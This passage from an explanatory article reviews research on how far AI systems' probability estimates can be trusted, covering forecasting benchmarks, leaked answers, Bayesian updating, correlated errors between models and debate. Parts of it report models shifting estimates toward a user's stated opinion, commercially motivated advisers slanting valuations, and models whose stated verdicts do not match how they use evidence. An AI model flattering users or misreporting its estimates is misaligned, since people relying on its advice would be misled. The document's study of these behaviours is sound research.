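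Each provider commits to a rule for how its system will converse, for example by releasing a model with fixed weights. The user knows these rules, talks to the systems, and then chooses an action. If a perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to the best action given everything she and the systems know, she does just as well in every equilibrium among the misaligned advisers.

Any adviser could switch to a rule that shows the decision-maker her best action. In equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so each is at least as well off as it would be if she took that action. Any weighted average of the advisers' utilities, including the one that matches hers, is therefore at least as high as it would be if she took that action.

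Two further results hold under weaker assumptions about the user. In the first, she simply reports how good each action looks to her at every stage and chooses with some random error. She still does nearly as well as she would with an aligned adviser, provided that such an adviser could have taught her roughly what each action was worth. In the second, she tries all the systems and then uses only the one that serves her best. Because the systems compete to be chosen, she gets a nearly optimal result with no further assumption about how the information is distributed.

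These results are about how good the user's decisions are. They don't establish honest reporting in the earlier sense, since any one adviser's estimate may still be slanted. They also assume a shared prior, so they don't cover advisers that mislead her because they started from different beliefs.

Collina and colleagues tested the assumption about utilities by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under each of up to 100 rewordings of one prompt. The best weighted combination of these judgements matched the model's judgements under the original prompt much better than those from any single rewording did. They found the same with film ratings and answers to opinion polls. However, the errors from rewording one prompt probably go in many directions, which may not be true of the errors of commercial systems.

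In the medical example, suppose the patient would do best without any drug. That advice would hurt both companies, and the average of their systems' valuations overrates every prescription by 0.1 compared with no treatment. With ten companies, each selling a different drug, the average would overrate each prescription by only 0.02. But if every system overrated all prescriptions by 0.2, adding more systems wouldn't help, because no set of positive weights can cancel a bias they all share.

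## What tests of AI systems' estimates have found

Researchers have started to test whether the AI systems now on sale share biases, and how far their estimates fall short of the conditions for taking them at face value. Theory can't answer either question. Researchers can control what a model reads and ask it the same question twice without it remembering the first time, which is rarely possible with people. Most published scores, however, only compare final estimates with outcomes, which shows how good the estimates are but not what produced them.

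### Accuracy on resolved questions

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on questions about events that haven't happened yet. Some questions come from data series such as economic statistics and share prices, and others from prediction markets and similar platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

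If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the observed one about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. The results are therefore compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it. The institute last collected superforecasters' estimates in 2024 and relies on a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving systems with a fixed human baseline.

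Results on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, have changed quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests between AI systems and professional forecasters, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and the AI systems trailed by 9 to 20 points in all of them. The professionals were still ahead when Metaculus (2026) launched a new benchmark in February. On September 5, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with one of the AI entrants, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests.

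A high score doesn't show whether the system had any information its user lacked. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. A system could therefore rank near the top by copying the market price, and a user who can already see that price would learn nothing from it. By contrast, the Hindustan Times article says a company called Mantic gives its system paywalled data. Most users would lack that information.

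Accuracy also differs from calibration. Suppose half of all orders arrive on time, and one forecaster says 0.5 for every order. It is calibrated, and its average squared error is 0.25. A second forecaster says 0.95 for orders that arrive on time 80% of the time and 0.05 for orders that arrive on time 20% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.18, lower because it distinguishes orders that are likely to be on time from those likely to be late. A ranking by accuracy puts the second forecaster first, although it is badly calibrated.

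### Leaked answers

Developers often test their systems on past events to avoid waiting for outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that answers can leak into such tests in many ways, which makes claims of matching or beating human forecasters hard to trust. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of leak. The system may receive data that nobody had at the time, such as a later revision of a statistic, or the answer may already be in the model's weights because its training text covered the event. Cleaning the test data doesn't help with the second kind.

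A leaked answer is private information that the experimenter doesn't know about, and it makes the system look better informed or better at reasoning than it will be on new questions. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests avoid this problem by asking about future events. Their scores are the best evidence on accuracy, but they can't be used to separate the effects of a system's prior, its information and misreporting, because all three affect the final estimate.

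### Consistency across related questions

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests whether a system's probabilities for related questions are consistent, which can be done without knowing the outcomes. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1. Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. If one event implies another, the first can't be more probable than the second. Other checks cover conditional probabilities and events joined by "and" or "or".

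Suppose an agent has the same information both times and gives on-time delivery a probability of 0.8 and late delivery 0.3. No prior or private information can explain the pair, so the error must be in the agent's reasoning or reporting. A system that searches the web separately for each question, however, might have found different articles. A reader learns much less when an agent passes the checks, since 0.8 and 0.2 are consistent, and so are 0.1 and 0.9.

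*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) notes that in earlier studies larger models broke logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones. AI systems may still have trouble with conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. This matters for the odds rule because a likelihood ratio is one conditional probability divided by another.

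### Whether revisions are predictable

The revision tests described earlier examined how an agent responds to another's estimate. A related test needs only one agent. If an agent at 0.8 expects to be at 0.85 after thinking further, it should be at 0.85 now. Under its own prior, the average of its possible later estimates must equal its present one, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of its next revision from its present estimate.

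He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this by fitting a straight line,

revision = constant + M × starting estimate

M, the Martingale Score, should be zero. If M is 0.1, an estimate that starts at 0.9 will on average move 0.08 further upward than one that starts at 0.1. A positive score is what He and colleagues call belief entrenchment, because high estimates then tend to go up and low ones down.

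One study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, under three sets of instructions and on three kinds of question. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average score per step of reasoning was 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for decisions on academic papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

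The models received no new evidence while they reasoned about a forecast, so new information can't explain the drift. Overly cautious initial estimates could, but the results from He and colleagues count against this as the usual explanation. If a model starts at 0.6 for events that happen 70% of the time and at 0.4 for events that happen 30% of the time, good reasoning would push the high estimates up and the low ones down. If this were the usual cause, models with higher scores should end up with good forecasts. Instead, scores near zero went with a squared error just under 0.25, the error from always answering 0.5, and scores around 0.04 went with a larger error.

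Confidence was measured indirectly, by having another model read the reasoning and judge how confident it sounded. A text that opens tentatively and ends firmly could produce a positive score through its style alone. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the same score, warns that errors in the measured beliefs bias the score. Random errors in the starting estimate can't account for the positive scores, because they would push the score down. An estimate that is too high by accident will probably be lower next time.

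Models can also overreact. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) gave Qwen3-32B the last 40 values of an artificial series and asked for the next two. When the model raised its forecast, the next value tended to fall short of it. The effect was strongest in series where shocks fade quickly and weakest where they last. The researchers had generated the series, so the model had no private information. Either a prior that most series are persistent or a habit of extrapolating would produce this pattern.

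### With and without the evidence

The most direct way to separate a model's evidence from its prior is to ask the question twice. One copy of the model gets the question alone, and a fresh copy gets the question with the evidence. Then

weight given to the evidence = odds with the evidence ÷ odds without it

Suppose the buyer's agent reports odds of 2:1 before it sees a shipping notice, and a fresh copy that has seen the notice reports 4:1. The agent therefore gave the notice a weight of 2:1, which is the number she needs for the odds rule. A person who had already read the notice couldn't reliably tell her what odds they would have given without it.

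The test also cancels some misreporting, but not all. If the agent doubled its true odds of 2:1 and 4:1, it would report 4:1 and 8:1, and the ratio would still be 2:1. If it instead added 0.1 to each probability, the ratio would be about 2.7:1.

A researcher also needs the evidence's true likelihood ratio to check whether the model weighed the evidence correctly. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) obtained it by inventing the scenario and the evidence. The prompt gives the prior probability of a claim without revealing whether it is true. Two sources each issue three reports on the claim. Each report is right 65% of the time, so a single report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.86. The reports from one source may be independent, partly dependent or identical, and the prompt says how dependent they are.

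The probability depends heavily on whether the reports are independent. Suppose the prior is even and all six reports say the fact is true. If they are independent, the odds are 1.86⁶, about 41:1, and the probability is 0.98. If each source is only repeating itself, the six reports count as two, the odds are about 3.4:1, and the probability is 0.78.

With independent reports, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 743 of 744 cases, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744. Both did almost as well when the reports were dependent. Two smaller models made different mistakes. GPT-6 Luna's answers stayed close to the prior, and more than half of them repeated it. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted dependent reports as if they were nearly independent. When three agreeing reports came from one source repeating itself, they should have counted as one report, but Haiku gave them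 the weight of 2.9.

Instructing models to count each source only once helped or hurt depending on the model. When the reports were independent, the instruction made Opus's and Sol's answers worse, because following it meant ignoring good evidence, but it moved Luna's answers closer to the truth. When the reports were identical, it almost eliminated Haiku's error. A user who wants to correct a model's reasoning therefore has to know which mistake that model makes.

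In a further experiment, Shao and colleagues described the degree of dependence between reports in words instead of numbers. Opus then matched the exact answer in only 319 of 998 cases, and Sol in 435. The exact answer depended on numbers the models hadn't seen, so their misses aren't evidence of bad reasoning. They had to supply their own view of how dependent the reports were, which is a prior about what the evidence means. The best current models can apply Bayes' rule almost perfectly when someone states every number, but nobody states all the numbers for a real supplier.

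### When the model supplies its own likelihoods

For ordinary questions, a researcher can compare a model's update with the likelihood ratio implied by the model's own probabilities. Imran and colleagues did this with the probabilities that models assign to pieces of text. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers measured how much more probable the remark was after one author's name than after the other, and how much the remark changed the odds between the two names. They used separate copies of the model for each figure.

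In the models whose figures the paper tabulates, the correlation between the actual update in log odds and the update implied by the model's own likelihoods ranged from 0.48 to 0.74, and was higher in larger models. But all the models tested updated less than their likelihoods implied. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, the update in log odds was 0.46 times the implied update, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 2.9. The study covered only models with up to about 15 billion parameters that had not been further trained as assistants. Imran and colleagues also doubt that the probability a model gives a phrase is a good measure of how far it believes the phrase. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also make the updates look too small.

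Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a different departure from Bayes' rule. In their model of how an AI system combines its own view with an outside answer,

final odds = (the model's own odds)ʷ × weight given to the outside answer

Bayes' rule requires w, the exponent on a model's own odds, to be 1. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. Suppose a model's own odds favour 127, the correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15, over 137 by 16:1. A calculator then reports 137, which the model treats as 8:1 evidence for that answer. The model should still favour 127 by 2:1. But if w is 0.5, its own odds shrink to 4:1, and it favours 137 by 2:1.

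To an observer, this model would wrongly seem to have a weak prior or to trust calculators heavily. A single pair of questions wouldn't reveal the actual problem, so the researcher has to vary the model's starting odds while keeping the outside answer equally strong.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. When its prompt included experimental evidence, its estimate fell to 0.51. An explicit calculation that combined the prior with the evidence gave 0.74. The paper concludes that the model didn't use its prior. But the fall could also mean that the model treated the evidence as about 23 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true, and this one case doesn't show which explanation is right.

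Asking a model to state its own prior and likelihoods is also a weak test of updating when its answers are extreme. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models' stated conclusions matched the ones implied by their stated priors and likelihoods, but the models often gave extreme answers. In one of the paper's studies, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite. An infinite ratio implies certainty from almost any prior, so a match reveals little about how the model updates.

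Studies of real news have to use a rougher standard. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes an earlier project, EvolveCast, which compared changes in models' estimates after news items with changes in the Metaculus community's forecast in 1,613 cases. The researchers judged that the models tended to revise too little. But the community may have learned other things in the same period, so the change in its forecast isn't a reliable measure of the news item's likelihood ratio.

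### Attempts to elicit a model's prior

An older method, borrowed from psychology, is meant to recover the whole prior. Zhu and Griffiths applied it to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024). The model sees some data and makes an estimate. A program generates new data as if that estimate were true, a fresh copy of the model makes an estimate from the new data, and the cycle repeats. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains.

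Suppose that good suppliers deliver on time 80% of the time and bad ones 40%, and that the model's prior for a good supplier is 0.6. After one on-time delivery, its posterior is 0.75; after one late delivery, it is 1/3. If the model answers "good" with those probabilities, then over many rounds the share of "good" answers settles at the prior of 0.6, whatever the first delivery was. The reason is similar to the one behind Samet's test, in which repeated averaging left the prior's expectation unchanged.

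The method works only if the model's answers are random draws from its posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines models that instead answer deterministically. In the supplier example, a model that always named the likelier type would say "good" after an on-time delivery and "bad" after a late one. The share of "good" answers would then settle at 2/3 for any prior between 1/3 and 3/4, so a researcher who took that share as the prior would be measuring the delivery rates instead.

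*AutoElicit* (2024) examines whether a model uses the prior it states. It compares the prior the model gives when asked with a hidden prior inferred from the model's in-context predictions.

Developers can also change a model's prior by adding a sentence to the prompt. One prompt in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) includes the statement that "most forecasting questions of this kind resolve NO" and an instruction to weigh base rates heavily. A user who can't see such instructions doesn't know what prior to divide out of the model's reported estimate. She can still compare the model's estimates with and without the evidence, since the hidden instructions are the same both times.

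### Is training data prior or information?

A model that answers without any documents still draws on its training text, and the with-and-without test counts all of that text as part of the prior. This can mislead researchers, as an example from *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) shows. Economists use language models to judge from a central bank's statements where inflation is going. A model asked about a statement from 2021 may have been trained on commentary from 2022 reporting that inflation rose. Showing it the statement would then barely change its estimate. A researcher might conclude that the model gives new evidence too little weight, when its estimate already reflected the outcome.

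The paper uses two methods to detect this. One is to give the model only a date and ask about an outcome it could have learned only from later text. The other is to compare versions of a model whose training stopped at different dates, to see whether each does better on outcomes its training text could have covered. The second method extends the with-and-without test to training, since the earlier version was trained without the later text. It needs many outcomes to give a clear answer, and according to the paper, a single year has too few to show whether a model has memorized individual quarters.

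Training text counts as information for a user only if it contains something she didn't know. A model's starting estimate can therefore be evidence for a buyer but not for a trader who has read all the same reviews. A developer could find out how much of the estimate comes only from the model's random starting weights by training the model several times on the same text, with different starting weights each time.

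Two models trained on the same text share something like a common prior, so when they agree, the second estimate gives the user no new evidence.

### Agreement between models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

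*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These shared errors weakened a majority vote of 15 models, which was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4%, but a user wouldn't have known which one to follow.

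Forecasts have the same problem. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest general-purpose models make tightly correlated predictions, so a second forecast from the same model adds little. Shao and colleagues cite a formula for how little. If the errors of k forecasters are normally distributed, with equal variance and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the group is worth

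k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, fifteen models are worth about 1.9 independent ones. With 0.8, they are worth 1.2.

Models' errors can be correlated for several reasons, and the correlation alone doesn't show which one applies. The models may share a prior or have learned the same false claim, or the question may have a faulty answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists similar possibilities for a small set of science questions on which models from OpenAI and Anthropic were confidently wrong in the same way. Correlation can also have a harmless cause, such as good forecasters using the same public evidence. That would be consistent with a finding cited in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) that more accurate models' forecasts are closer to the combined forecasts of people.

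### Whether debate adds information

Developers often let models discuss a question before they vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that, in its model of debate, discussion doesn't change the expected probability of the correct answer from round to round if each participant's belief already equals the average of the others' beliefs.

The theorem concerns the probability an agent gives to the correct answer, which real information raises on average. This is consistent with the rule that a Bayesian's estimate of an event should never drift in a predictable direction. Suppose an agent at 0.5 receives a signal that is right 80% of the time, and moves to 0.8 or 0.2. Its average estimate of the event is still 0.5, but the probability it gives to the correct answer is 0.8 in four cases out of five and 0.2 in the fifth, which averages 0.68. If debate leaves this second average at 0.5, the participants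 have told each other nothing useful.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this theorem alongside another from 2025, which gives conditions under which debate does beat a majority vote. The two theorems depend on different assumptions about what participants can learn from one another.

Experiments have not yet settled when debate helps. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), deliberation seemed to improve forecasts when the models were diverse. Giving each model different background material should have made deliberation more valuable, since the models had more to exchange, but the effect was no larger than when all of them had the same material. Most likely, the material, which consisted of summaries of Metaculus comments, wasn't useful. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues for giving each model its own documents,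 and adds that the models must then share their reasons as well as their conclusions. This setup also gives a researcher more control over what each model knows, so if the models' estimates converge after they exchange documents, their disagreement came from information.

### Estimates that follow the user's opinion

If a buyer tells her agent that she expects a delivery to be on time and the agent then raises its estimate, it may be flattering her, but it may also be treating her opinion as evidence, as a Bayesian would. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by asking models how likely an outcome was in three versions of the same case. In the first, nobody expressed an opinion. In the second, a person with a common first name believed the outcome would happen. In the third, the user did. The difference between the estimates in the second and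 third versions measures how much further the model shifts its estimate because the opinion is the user's.

The cases were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a culture would accept it. The table converts the average changes in log odds into factors by which the odds rose or fell, assuming the paper uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Effect of a third person's opinion | Further effect when the opinion is the user's |
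|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | × 0.96 | × 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | × 0.92 | × 1.87 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | × 1.30 | × 1.42 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | × 1.20 | × 1.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | × 1.38 | × 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | × 1.09 | × 1.07 |

The user's opinion would raise an estimate of 0.5 to about 0.76 in the smallest model and to less than 0.52 in Claude Haiku 4.5. These models are smaller or older than the leading ones of 2026, so the table may not describe the behavior users now see.

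The control is imperfect because a buyer who says she expects an order to arrive may have phoned the supplier, so a model could reasonably trust her more than a stranger called Emma. Part of the further effect may be a sensible response to private information. The test also can't show whether the model's estimate changed or it only reported a more agreeable number. Atwell and colleagues make no claim about internal states and treat the stated probabilities as behaviour.

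Agreeing with the user sometimes made a model's estimate more consistent with its own stated prior and likelihoods. If the model had moved too little towards the outcome, the user's opinion usually brought its estimate closer to the value implied by that prior and those likelihoods, but if it had already moved too far, the opinion pushed the estimate further away. Because any improvement comes from agreeing with the user, such a model's estimate will get worse when the user's opinion points the other way.

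Atwell and colleagues then trained the smallest model to give estimates consistent with its own priors and likelihoods. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from a factor of 3.2 to 1.13. But the effect of a third person's opinion rose from almost nothing to a factor of 1.9, which means the model kept much of its responsiveness to opinions.

The buyer can avoid this problem by asking the agent before giving her own view. If she gives her view first, the agent's answer may already reflect her evidence, and she would count that evidence twice when combining the answer with her own estimate.

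### Stated and internal estimates

A direct test for misreporting would compare the probability a model states with one that researchers read from its internal workings. He et al. measured only what models express, because they regard measuring internal belief as an open research problem.

Kawada and Kellis come closest to such a comparison, although they studied answers rather than probabilities. They asked models to check whether a proposed answer was valid, and separately asked them to solve the problem with the same answer given as a suggestion. On some logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggestions they had correctly rejected when checking them.

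The researchers then altered the models' internal activity. In a Llama model, they found a signal that encoded whether the suggestion was valid, but changing it barely affected the final answer. In a Gemma model, the corresponding change did affect the answer. When they changed a model's answer by altering its internal activity, its stated verdict on the suggestion could change afterwards to match.

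So a model's stated assessment of a piece of evidence may have little to do with how it uses that evidence. The part of the network that produces the assessment may not control the answer. This need not be dishonest in the sense of the scoring-rule examples, where an agent knew its true estimate and gained by stating another. These experiments also don't show a model that internally holds 0.8 and reports 0.9. A buyer who wants to know how much weight her agent gives to a shipping notice will learn more by comparing its estimates with and without the notice than by asking it.
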